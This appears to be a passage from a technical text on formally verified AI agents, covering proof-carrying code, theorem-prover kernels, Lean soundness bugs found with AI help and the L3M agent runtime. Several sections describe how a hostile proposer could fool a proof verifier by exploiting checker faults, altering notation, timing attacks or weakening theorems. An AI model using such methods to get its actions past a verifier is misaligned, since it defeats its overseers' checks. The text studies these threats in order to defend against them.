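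Better drafts make the system faster. When Zhou and colleagues varied the drafts from random to nearly perfect, the share of solver calls avoided rose from 24% to 90%. On a power plant scheduling problem, drafts from a language model with 8 billion parameters made runs 2.96 times as fast on average, for 2.1% extra cost. The adversary that tried to break the limits removed this speedup, because the solver had to choose every action. Another adversary, which tried to raise costs without restraint, exceeded the nominal cost budget on the power plant problem but broke no hard limit.

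The fallback must be ready in time, and the solver took at least 98% of the computing time in the power plant tests. If a plant could keep up with demand only because the language model's drafts were usually good, it would have no usable fallback when the drafts were bad.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

A system can also have a suitable fallback and fail to choose it because it misjudges the state it is in. This happened to a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The taxi checked no proofs, but it had set manoeuvres to perform after a collision. A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her with it. She survived with severe injuries.

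The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission includes an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The taxi was meant to make an emergency stop after a serious frontal collision and to move to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic, after a less serious one. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that tracked objects for the collision system could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software classified the collision as a side impact and selected the pull-over response. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident.

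The taxi was supposed to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition" by pulling over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the term means only a stable, stopped state, not necessarily the one with the least risk. Leaving the flow of traffic usually makes another crash less likely, but it was a terrible choice with a person under the car. The dragging ended only because the pedestrian's body resisted the wheels' motion, and the mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a separate stop. Otherwise, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

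Koopman argues that the taxi had enough recent information to suggest that it had struck a pedestrian, and should have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within about five seconds, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The company stated that a taxi with the updated software would have stayed where it was, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Doing nothing was the right fallback once the taxi had stopped, but would have been wrong two seconds earlier, when the taxi was still moving towards the pedestrian.

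## How does proof-carrying code let a computer run a stranger's program?

Eighteen years before the suggester-verifier agent, *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described a way to run untrusted programs using the same division of labour. In this scheme, called proof-carrying code, the producer of a program sends it with a formal proof that it is safe, and the computer that receives it, the host, checks the proof before running the program.

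Their test case was the packet filter, a short program that inspects each packet of data from a network and decides whether to pass it to an application. Filters run fastest inside the operating system, but a faulty one there can overwrite other programs' data or crash the machine. The host can guard against this by interpreting the filter, checking each instruction as it runs, or by inserting a check before every memory access, but both methods slow the filter down on every packet. A digital signature avoids this slowdown but only shows where a program came from, and a trusted author can sign an unsafe program. With a proof, the host does all its checking once, before the filter runs.

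### Turning a program into a formula

The host first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a precondition, which describes what the host guarantees when it starts the program, and the axioms and rules that a proof may use. It also contains a verification-condition generator, a procedure that turns a program into a formula. If the formula is true, the program will never do anything the policy forbids.

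The generator works backwards from the last instruction, computing what must be true before each instruction for the rest of the program to be safe. Suppose the host gives a filter each packet as an array A with n entries, numbered from 0. In a simplified version of Necula and Lee's policy, the precondition is

n ≥ 8, and for every i, if 0 ≤ i < n, then safe(i),

where safe(i) means that the filter may read entry i. The filter reads a position k from entry 1 of the packet and then reads the entry at that position:

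1. k := A[1]
2. if k ≥ n, go to line 4
3. x := A[k]
4. stop

| Point in the program | What must be true there |
|---|---|
| Before line 4 | Nothing |
| Before line 3 | safe(k) |
| Before line 2 | If k < n, then safe(k) |
| Before line 1 | safe(1), and if A[1] < n, then safe(A[1]) |

In the last row, A[1] replaces k because line 1 sets k to that value. The verification condition is that the precondition implies this last row for every possible packet. To prove this, we first get safe(1) from the precondition, since 0 ≤ 1 < 8 ≤ n. Entries are never negative, so if A[1] < n, the precondition also gives safe(A[1]).

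If the programmer leaves out line 2, the condition becomes safe(1) and safe(A[1]). This can't be proved, because a sender could put 1,000 in entry 1 of a packet with eight entries, and the filter would read memory outside the packet. Line 1 doesn't need such a comparison, because the precondition guarantees eight entries.

The producer runs the generator to get the formula it must prove, and the host runs the generator again on the program it receives. If somebody deletes line 2 in transit, the host computes a different formula and the old proof fails. If a changed program still has a valid proof, it is also safe.

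An instruction inside a loop has no fixed number of steps after it, so the producer also supplies an invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the start of the loop. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* gives the example of a function that adds up the numbers in a list. Its invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer. The verification condition requires a proof that the invariant holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves it, so the host does not have to take the invariant on trust.

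### The packet-filter experiments

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor and certified that the filters read and wrote only permitted memory.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check the proof (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
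| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. A simple theorem prover found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds, although Necula and Lee had to supply some facts of arithmetic along the way.

On a recording of 200,000 packets from a university network, the certified filters ran about ten times as fast as filters in the standard interpreter, the BSD Packet Filter, and about 25% faster than versions with inserted memory checks. The second comparison better measures how much run-time checks slow a filter, because both versions used the same hand-written instructions. The inserted checks were also looser, letting a filter read anywhere in the 2,048-byte block that held the packet.

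Checking the proof delays the start, so a certified filter saves time overall only after it has processed enough packets. For the TCP filter, this took 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter and 28,000 compared with the inserted checks. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so the filter made up for the delay in about 1 second and 28 seconds, respectively.

None of the four filters had a loop, but Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction checksum routine that had one. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version. They had to write the loop's invariant by hand, and they regarded finding invariants as the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. Proofs can also grow exponentially with program length, although none of theirs did.

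### A false rule in the trusted base

The proof checker was about five pages of C, but the host also had to trust the generator, the axioms and the description of the processor. These grew when the method moved from packet filters to Java. Appel (2001) notes in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that the generator in a version from Cedilla Systems had 23,000 lines of C. A bug in it could make the host check a proof of the wrong formula.

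The compiler in that version, Special J, relied on typing rules, which state what kind of data each operation may use. The host accepted these rules as axioms. Christopher League, working with Zhong Shao and Valery Trifonov, found that one was false. League (2002) shows in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* how an attacker could use the false rule.

A Java object comes with a table of methods, the functions that operate on it. To call a method on an object x, the compiled program finds the method in x's table and passes x to it. The faulty rule also allowed the program to pass a different object, y. If x stores the address of an array in a field where y stores an ordinary integer, the method from x's table treats y's integer as an address and writes to memory there, so an attacker can control where the program writes by setting the integer.

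A perfect checker would still accept the program's safety proof, just as it would accept a proof based on the false axiom about the pump's seal. The error went unnoticed for more than three years. *Typed compilation of objects* (League, 2003) gives the condition the rule omitted, which is that y must belong to the same class as x when the program runs.

### Appel's smaller trusted base

Appel had already proposed a way to avoid trusting such rules. His foundational version starts from ordinary logic and arithmetic and defines what each machine instruction does to the registers and memory. An instruction that would break the safety policy, such as reading a forbidden address, has no next state under this definition. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The producer must prove this directly about the machine code, so the host needs no verification-condition generator.

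The producer can still use typing rules, but has to prove each one from the definitions of the instructions. Special J's false rule would have failed here, because a consistent logic cannot prove a statement that contradicts those definitions.

Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, reduced the trusted base to under 2,700 lines. They put Special J's at 36,000 lines and those of ordinary Java systems at 50,000 to 200,000. They also cite a finding that early browsers with Java had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. A smaller trusted base leaves less room for bugs, which is also why designers of theorem provers keep the trusted part small.

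Of the remaining lines, 1,865 specify the logic, the processor and the safety property. They outnumber the lines of the checking program, and an error in them could make the host check the wrong theorem.

A smaller trusted base meant more work on the proofs. By 2001 Appel's group had written about 30,000 lines of proof, and had spent more than a year stuck on how to handle data that a program can change after creating it. According to the project's web page, Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, all the system's components were in place by 2005. The system could compile programs from the language ML to machine code for a real processor, with a proof that each program stayed within its permitted memory.

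### How it compares with a suggester-verifier agent

| | Proof-carrying code | Suggester-verifier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted party | The producer, who supplies a program and a proof | The proposer, which supplies an action and a proof |
| Statement to prove | The verification condition, which follows from the safety policy and the program | The target theorem for the present observation and the proposed action |
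| When checking takes place | Once, before the program first runs | Each time the proposer submits an action |
| Result if the proof is invalid | The host refuses to run the program | The agent takes the fallback action |
| Guarantee if the proof is valid | The program obeys the safety policy | The action has at least the expected utility of the fallback |

Refusing to run a packet filter is usually harmless, because the operating system keeps running without it. But an agent already controlling a pumping station needs a fallback for when the verifier rejects its proposal.

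The main difference is what the proof has to establish. Memory safety is a modest property that even a filter rejecting every packet has. The same policy works for every filter, and it concerns only a processor, which engineers built to follow a written specification. The agent's proof has to show that an action is at least as good as the fallback. That depends on pumps, weather, people and what the agent does later, and the definition of EU has to describe them all.

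A modest property is also easier to prove. Appel suggests treating the task like type checking, which a compiler does automatically, rather than like proving that a program does its job correctly. A producer who cannot find a proof can add a run-time check, such as the comparison in line 2 of the example. A proposer at the pumping station could similarly offer to rebuild the control system only if a trial run succeeds. It would still have to prove that rebuilding after a successful trial is at least as good as waiting, which may be the hardest part of the original proof.

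### L3M: agents that write their own tools

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language-model agents. L3M is a runtime, the software that carries out a model's requests to read files, use the network and so on. An agent can write a new tool as a program in Lean and start using it without asking a person for further permission. L3M is designed on the assumption that hostile text, for example on a web page, may already have taken control of the model.

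The program's type lists the kinds of access it needs, and Lean's type checker confirms that the program uses no others, so the agent does not submit a separate safety proof. Every operation on files or the network also requires a token, which the runtime creates only if the agent has the relevant permission. A tool that counts unfinished items in source code needs only to read files, so it can run without review. A tool that fetches a web page without declaring network access fails the type check. L3M also rejects programs that add their own axioms.

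Eisenach and colleagues prove theorems about individual checks in the running code. They prove that the text of an accepted file path cannot lead outside the agent's directories, that a new agent starts with no more permissions than the agent that created it, and that an accepted tool directly names only approved components. The runtime can also restore a file after a logged edit, as long as Git, the version-control system it uses, returns the data it stored.

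Other protections lack a complete proof. A code scan prevents programs from forging tokens, and a runtime check blocks file links that lead out of the permitted directories. No theorem covers the whole runtime or shows that a malicious program is harmless while L3M is loading it. The trusted base includes Lean's kernel and compiler, Linux, Git and the model provider's service, so it is far larger than Appel's. There is also no theorem showing that a permitted action is wise, and an agent that can read a password and publish files can publish the password.

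The restrictions reduce what agents can do. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Some agents had no command shell and could take only actions that L3M could undo or whose scope a token had limited in advance. They solved 27.0% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. With a shell and no review, the same model in the same runtime solved 41.7%. Tools that the agents wrote themselves changed the result by one task. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, solved 59.5% with the same model and its permission checks off, but Eisenach and colleagues had not yet tuned L3M for performance.

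Eisenach and colleagues also consider letting agents improve L3M's own source code. A change that makes one of the theorems false will not compile, but an agent could weaken the theorem until the change compiles. The researchers therefore want someone other than the agent to control the theorem statements and judge every change against them, including any new assumptions in its proofs.

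## How do theorem provers keep the part they must trust small?

A theorem prover is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks the result. Most of its code searches for proofs, simplifies formulas or makes the program pleasant to use, and this code changes often and has bugs. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) repeats J Moore's remark that the prover NQTHM was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, until Natarajan Shankar used it on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Before then, Moore said, anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them. Designers have two main ways to avoid having to trust the whole program. They can let only a small kernel create theorems, or they can have the prover write out each proof for a separate program to check.

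### Theorems that only the kernel can make

In 1972 Robin Milner wrote a proof checker at Stanford called LCF, named after the logic it used, the Logic for Computable Functions. It stored every proof in full, and long proofs did not fit in the computer's memory. The computer could address little more than 1 MB, which dozens of researchers shared (Paulson 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). After moving to Edinburgh around 1973, Milner solved this with a new system that performed each step of a proof but kept only the theorem. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon compares it to a lecturer with a small blackboard who wipes off the early steps to make room for later ones.

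Without the proof steps, the system needed another way to ensure that everything it stored as a theorem had been proved. Milner made theorems an abstract data type, a type whose internal form the rest of the program cannot access. Only a few functions can create a theorem, and each corresponds to an axiom or a rule of the logic. The compiler rejects any other code that would create one. Milner and his colleagues designed the programming language ML partly to enforce this restriction.

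The following kernel is written in OCaml, a descendant of ML. It implements the earlier toy theory about the pump. The theory's one rule is called modus ponens.

```ocaml
type formula = Atom of string | If of formula * formula

let seal_new   = Atom "the seal is new"
let pump_holds = Atom "the pump will hold"
let axioms     = [seal_new; If (seal_new, pump_holds)]

module Kernel : sig
  type thm
  val axiom : formula -> thm
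  val modus_ponens : thm -> thm -> thm
  val statement : thm -> formula
end = struct
  type thm = Theorem of formula
  let axiom f =
    if List.mem f axioms then Theorem f else failwith "not an axiom"
  let modus_ponens (Theorem f) (Theorem p) =
    match f with
    | If (a, b) when a = p -> Theorem b
    | _ -> failwith "the rule does not apply"
  let statement (Theorem f) = f
end
```

Code outside the kernel can use only what is declared between `sig` and the first `end`, which is the type `thm` and three functions. The label `Theorem`, which marks a formula as proved, is not declared there. If a programmer writes `Theorem (Atom "the reservoir is full")` outside the kernel, the compiler rejects the program.

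A tactic is a program that starts from the goal and looks for simpler goals that would be enough to prove it. This one searches the axioms for an "if" statement that ends in the goal, then tries to prove the first half of that statement:

```ocaml
let rec prove goal =
  try Kernel.axiom goal
  with Failure _ ->
    let leads_to_goal = function If (_, b) -> b = goal | _ -> false in
    match List.find_opt leads_to_goal axioms with
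    | Some (If (a, _) as rule) ->
        Kernel.modus_ponens (Kernel.axiom rule) (prove a)
    | _ -> failwith "no proof found"
```

When the tactic is asked to prove `pump_holds`, it finds the second axiom, proves `seal_new` from the first, and passes both theorems to the kernel, which returns the theorem that the pump will hold. If the programmer had passed the two theorems in the wrong order, the kernel would have raised an error, because "the seal is new" is not an "if" statement. If someone put the useless axiom "if the pump will hold, the pump will hold" at the front of the list, the tactic would call itself until it ran out of memory. Neither mistake can produce a theorem that doesn't follow from the axioms.

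The same is true of much larger tactics. HOL Light, a prover for higher-order logic, has a procedure for real arithmetic that fills several dozen pages of code. Harrison notes in *HOL Light* that a bug in this procedure would normally cause an error. The procedure could also return a different true theorem from the one requested, so the caller should check that they match. The verifier in a suggester-verifier agent makes the same check when it requires the last line of a proof to be the target theorem.

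### Proof objects and the de Bruijn criterion

The other approach is to keep the proof, as in Automath, which N. G. de Bruijn conceived in 1968. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) calls it the first theorem prover that actually worked. Automath inspired the calculus behind Rocq, formerly known as Coq.

A user of such a system writes a script with instructions like "use induction, then simplify". The prover carries these out and records each rule application in a proof object. For the pump, the proof object could be as short as `modus_ponens(axiom 2, axiom 1)`. A checker can verify it without any search. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, say that a prover meets the "de Bruijn criterion" if a small independent program can check its proofs. The checker stays small even if the proof takes up megabytes,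 and people who distrust the prover can write their own checker.

| | Protected theorem type (LCF) | Stored proof object (de Bruijn) |
|---|---|---|
| What remains after a proof | The theorem | The theorem and a record of every step |
| Memory and storage | Little, however long the proof | Grows with the proof |
| Independent rechecking | Only if someone adds a way to record the steps | Any checker for the same logic can do it |
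| What a sceptic must trust | The kernel and the language that protects it | A checker of the sceptic's choice and the software it runs on |

Memory still matters. Paulson, writing on a 32 GB machine, observes that proofs have grown as fast as computers, and that Rocq's users have many tricks for shrinking proof objects. But the two approaches differ less than they appear to in the table. Harrison notes in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that an LCF kernel does check a complete proof, though the proof exists only while the program runs. Programmers can easily make the kernel record the steps as well. HOL Light can already write logs that Isabelle, a prover with quite different internals, can check.

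A stored proof object seems the better fit for a suggester-verifier agent, because the proposer can run on a separate computer and send only text. In an LCF prover, the proposer's tactics would run inside the same program as the kernel, and only the programming language would keep them apart. Harrison knew this separation could fail, because OCaml at the time let a program change the letters of a string after creating it. Code that kept a reference to a name could then alter that name inside a formula the kernel had already approved. A mathematician is very unlikely to do this by accident, but a hostile proposer might look for such a gap.

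### How small are the kernels in use?

HOL Light has one of the smallest trusted kernels. Its logic consists of ten inference rules, three axioms and two rules for making definitions, which Harrison's kernel implements in about 400 lines. In *HOL Light*, pqnelson counted 396 lines in the 2016 version, excluding comments and blank lines. Debian's *fusion.ml* (2012), from an earlier release, has 671 lines with comments and blank lines included.

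Isabelle also follows Milner's design. In *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel say that everything in Isabelle rests on a kernel that uses abstract types and doesn't need to store proofs. Its developers have also made Isabelle fast, partly by letting the kernel do several things at once. Roßkopf and Nipkow report that this once led to a soundness problem. They built a separate checker for proofs exported from Isabelle and proved that it accepts only theorems of Isabelle's underlying logic. So far, the checker can handle theories of moderate size.

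Rocq and Lean check proof objects. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes Lean's kernel as small, but it is much larger than HOL Light's. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) asked on a Lean users' forum how many lines they have to trust. Floris van Doorn replied, with some hesitation, that he believed it was about 20,000, and that nobody had set out to make the kernel as small as possible. Part of the difference comes from the logic. Lean's kernel often has to work out whether two expressions compute to the same value, and quickly enough for a very large library.

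Lean's users can compensate by checking a proof with more than one program. According to Van Doorn, the independent checkers that can handle Lean's main mathematical library had 6,000 to 8,000 lines each, including code for displaying formulas. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares such programs, now lists more than 30, some of them variants of one another, in languages that include C++, Python and Fortran. A false proof would have to get past every checker the user runs, which is unlikely if different people wrote them and made different mistakes. Agreement between checkers is weaker evidence when one is a translation of another, and it is no evidence against an error in the logic they share.

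### Who checks the kernel?

A small kernel can still contain errors. HOL, the ancestor of HOL Light, had rules for introducing definitions that Gordon says seemed "obviously correct", but Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed a flaw. The rules allowed a user to define a constant c as the statement "any two things of type α are equal", where α stands for any type. This statement is true if α has only one member, but false if α is the type of truth values, which has two. A user could therefore prove both c and its negation, and from that contradiction prove anything. The developers fixed the problem by restricting the rules.

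Most of the programming errors have been in how kernels rename variables. If "for every number x there is a number y greater than x" is true, it remains true when x is replaced by any particular number. But if the kernel simply replaces x with y, the result is "there is a number y greater than y", which is false. A correct kernel first renames the y already in the statement, for example to z, which gives "there is a number z greater than y".

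Harrison set out to prove that HOL Light's kernel makes no such mistakes, using HOL Light itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stands in the way, because a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Harrison therefore proved two nearby results:

- Higher-order logic with one extra axiom proves that ordinary higher-order logic is consistent.
- Ordinary higher-order logic proves that a version without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

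Both proofs assign a set to each type in the logic. Without the axiom of infinity, every type can be a finite set, and one infinite set can contain them all. With the axiom, the types include the natural numbers, the collection of all sets of natural numbers, the collection of all sets of those, and so on. Higher-order logic cannot prove that any one set is large enough to contain this whole series, so Harrison's extra axiom states that such a set exists. This extra axiom is uncontroversial because standard set theory implies it.

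A bug in HOL Light could in principle have produced a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thinks an error never seen elsewhere is unlikely to appear in just this proof, and the proof can also be rechecked in Isabelle. The second result is still useful because almost all known bugs in these kernels would cause a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. But Harrison left out the rules for definitions, which had caused the trouble in HOL. He also verified a hand-written model of the OCaml code, and that model did not cover the gap with the strings.

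*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, added the definitions and proved that every rule is sound, meaning that a conclusion holds in every model in which the premises hold. Higher-order logic can prove this about its own rules because the statement does not claim that any model exists. Proving consistency from there requires assuming that a model exists, which Gödel's theorem prevents the logic from proving for itself. Kumar later worked on the suggester-verifier agent for Botworld.

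Kumar and colleagues then wrote a working kernel, closely following HOL Light's, and proved that it obeys these rules. They wrote it in CakeML, a relative of ML whose meaning is defined in higher-order logic, so their theorem is about the kernel's source code, not a simplified model of it.

### Candle, verified down to machine code

A faulty compiler can undo what a proof about a program's source code establishes, because the processor runs the compiled machine code. *Candle* (2025), by Oskar Abrahamsson, Kumar, Magnus Myreen and Thomas Sewell, presents a complete prover that solves this problem. Candle is a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, which has a verified compiler. The main theorem covers the machine code of the entire prover, including the part that compiles and runs whatever the user types in.

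Any program can print text that looks like a theorem. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that Candle therefore announces theorems on an output channel that only its kernel controls. The kernel sends each theorem with the definitions it depends on, and everything on the channel is guaranteed to be valid in higher-order logic. Before running a user's code, Candle checks that the code does not mention the channel or try to build theorems directly.

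Users still have to trust HOL4, the prover in which the team carried out the proofs. It is another member of the same family, and nobody has verified it to this standard. They also have to trust that the formal description of the processor matches the actual chip and that the program is loaded into memory correctly. The theorem allows Candle to stop early if it runs out of memory, in which case an agent would take the fallback action.

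Work on Lean has not reached this point. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) wrote a checker for Lean in Lean and proved parts of it correct. The work uncovered one soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

### Which theorem did the checker accept?

Pollack divides the problem of believing a machine-checked proof into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the proof follows the rules of the logic, which a machine can check. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formal statement means what people say it means. No machine can answer this, because it requires comparing the statement with an idea in somebody's head. Readers therefore need to understand the formal statement to know what a checked proof establishes.

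Readers can gain that understanding without going through the whole proof. They need the statement, any assumptions the proof relies on, and every definition the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. The checker verifies the lemmas. But readers also have to trust the tool that lists the assumptions, since the proof is too long to search by hand. So when Dvořák asked about the size of Lean's trusted code, he wanted to include the code that ensures a particular risky assumption appears in such a list.

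The text on the screen can also differ from what the kernel checks. The kernel works on an internal structure, and other code turns that structure into the text people read. If a proposer could install its own notation, it could make "EU(o, a) ≤ EU(o, d)" appear with the inequality sign reversed, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof of a statement no reader had seen. Pollack concludes that a prover needs an official notation simple enough to explain completely. Paulson says a dishonest contractor might tamper with the display to fake a verified operating system, though he thinks guarding against this smacks of paranoia. It is a reasonable precaution when the proposer is untrusted.

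A suggester-verifier agent may act thousands of times with nobody reading the theorems, so before its builders switch it on, they have to fix the form of the target theorem and understand every definition behind EU and the fallback policy. If a builder entered the utility scale upside down, so that 0 stood for the best outcome, even a flawless verifier would accept only actions that are provably at least as bad as the default.

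Paulson also gives a reason to read some of the proofs: when a definition is wrong, the proof often takes an unexpected course, which readers can notice if the proof is legible. Someone reading a legible proof that flooding the station is at least as good as waiting would quickly find the upside-down scale, but probably wouldn't find it by reading a proof object of several megabytes.

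## How reliable are real proof checkers?

Most people use a proof checker to prove true theorems, so they find faults in its kernel only by accident. In 2026 researchers began using capable AI systems to look for such faults deliberately. One researcher, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq. Others found faults in Lean, and between July and September its developers fixed several that would have let a hostile program prove any statement.

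### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, who had earlier tried to build a suggester-verifier agent for Botworld, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture. Both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it.

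In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian posted long extracts from the official account by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. Three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

The fault was in how the kernel handles inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. A list of pump readings, for example, is either empty or a reading followed by another list. A definition can also be nested, like that of a tree in which every branch holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts a nested definition into a simpler one, and it dropped some parts during the conversion without checking them. Lean's front end, which processes what users type, does check those parts, so only a program that sent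 its definition straight to the kernel could trigger the fault. De Moura calls it an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

Nanoda checked the parts that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug in a different check, and Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported the Nanoda bug, and the fix came out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so the proof passed only an older version of Nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

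The agent at the pumping station would act at once on a proof that diverting the load is at least as good as waiting, and that proof would not attract the scrutiny that a disproof of a famous conjecture was bound to get.

### Two months of repairs

Lean's developers repaired several faults that summer, including Kumar's. Lean (2026), in the notes for version 4.32.1, credits Patrick Hulin, who worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding another a few days earlier. A hostile program could use Hulin's fault only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a false theorem accepted. Hulin's fault did not affect Comparator, Lean's tool for checking proofs from people who might be cheating, but Kumar's did, according to Lean (2026) in the notes for version 4.32.2.

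Lean (2026) lists twelve soundness fixes and related improvements for version 4.33.0. Five of them repaired definite soundness faults, including the two from July, and two of those five faults affected Comparator's users. Version 4.33.1, released eleven days later, removed three more ways to derive a contradiction, and Lean (2026) encouraged everyone to install it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. In the notes for version 4.34.0, Lean (2026) describes the same three repairs and further defensive checks.

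| First release with the fix | Found by | What failed | Nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The kernel accepted a kind of incomplete definition | Not needed if the kernel runs in its own process |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Kumar, with AI assistance | Part of a nested definition escaped checking | Did not share the fault, but had another |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Stored results made some comparisons depend on earlier ones | Rejected the false proofs |
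| 4.33.1, 21 August | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | The kernel could mistake a statement for ordinary data | Accepted the false proof |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | A counter in the software beneath the kernel could overflow | Unaffected |

All three of Selsam's faults require deliberately constructed input. They matter to anyone who accepts proofs from an untrusted source, as a suggester-verifier agent does, but they don't threaten a mathematician checking her own work.

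### Faults underneath and beside the kernel

The overflowing counter was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while a Lean program runs, not in the kernel's own code. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the overflow could corrupt the kernel's data and make the kernel accept a contradiction. The developers also found that some official Linux releases of Lean used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, with bugs that could make Lean produce wrong results. A bug in either the runtime or GMP can make Lean accept a false theorem, but a count of the kernel's lines includes neither. Lean now requires a newer version of GMP and, by default, does not compute any number that takes up more than 128 MB.

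Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another fault, which came from Lean's compiled code. The security firm found it while testing an automated code review with GPT-5.6. A Lean proof can use the result of a long calculation run as compiled code without checking it. For one text-handling function, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers on an extreme input. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor displayed the blue ticks that normally mark a checked proof.

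This trick is easy to detect, because Lean records every use of compiled code as an extra axiom and can list the axioms behind any theorem. Lean's manual describes three standard axioms as benign. A verifier could reject any proof that relies on other axioms, which would have blocked this trick before anybody knew of the fault. The agent would lose some proofs that depend on heavy calculation and take the fallback action in those cases.

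### How much does a second checker help?

Suppose two checkers each accept one invalid proof in 10,000 by accident, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will accept the same invalid proof one time in 100 million. If a careless proposer submits 1,000 invalid proofs over the agent's lifetime, the expected number of wrong acceptances falls from 0.1 with one checker to 0.00001 with two.

These numbers do not apply to a proposer that searches for faults instead of submitting proofs at random. Once it finds a fault, it can use it every time until somebody repairs it, so the risk depends on how likely it is to find a usable fault in each checker. Suppose that this probability is 30% for each checker. If the faults are independent, the proposer can fool both with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The second checker therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about three instead of 10,000.

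Checkers for the same logic may also share a fault. If the proposer has a 5% chance of finding a fault that every checker shares, its chance of fooling two checkers rises from 9% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.09, or about 13.6%.

| Number of checkers | Accidental acceptances per 1,000 invalid proofs | Chance that a search succeeds, all faults separate | Chance that a search succeeds, 5% chance of a shared fault |
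|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 30% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 9% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 2.7% | 7.6% |

However many checkers the builders add, the last column never falls below 5%.

The percentages are invented, but real checkers can share faults. The release notes from July to September describe five faults that could affect someone checking proofs from an untrusted source: Selsam's three and the two that affected Comparator's users. Nanoda seems to have shared one of them. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but one in five is far higher than one in 10,000.

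In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena was testing 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Lean's official kernel and Nanoda rejected all 97, but nine other checkers accepted at least one. Those nine made 29 such mistakes, about 0.3 per invalid proof, yet six of them accepted the same proof. That would be very unlikely if the mistakes were independent. Some invalid proofs are harder to catch than others, and the six checkers include two pairs with nearly the same name, which probably share code. A proposer would look for these weak points. The perfect scores are only weak evidence that a checker has no undiscovered faults, since many of the tests come from known ones.

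A hostile proposer can also choose when to act. Suppose each of two checkers has a fault known to the proposer on one day in ten, independently of the other. Both are then vulnerable on about one day in a hundred, or three or four days a year. An accidental error would have to fall on one of those days to get past both checkers, but a hostile proposer can behave well until one arrives. Prompt updates reduce the number of such days. De Moura makes a similar argument in the extracts posted by skybrian. He says that checking with an independent kernel still works, because Kumar's proof needed two distinct bugs, but that people who rely on it must keep both programs up to date.

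### Keeping the proposer away from the kernel

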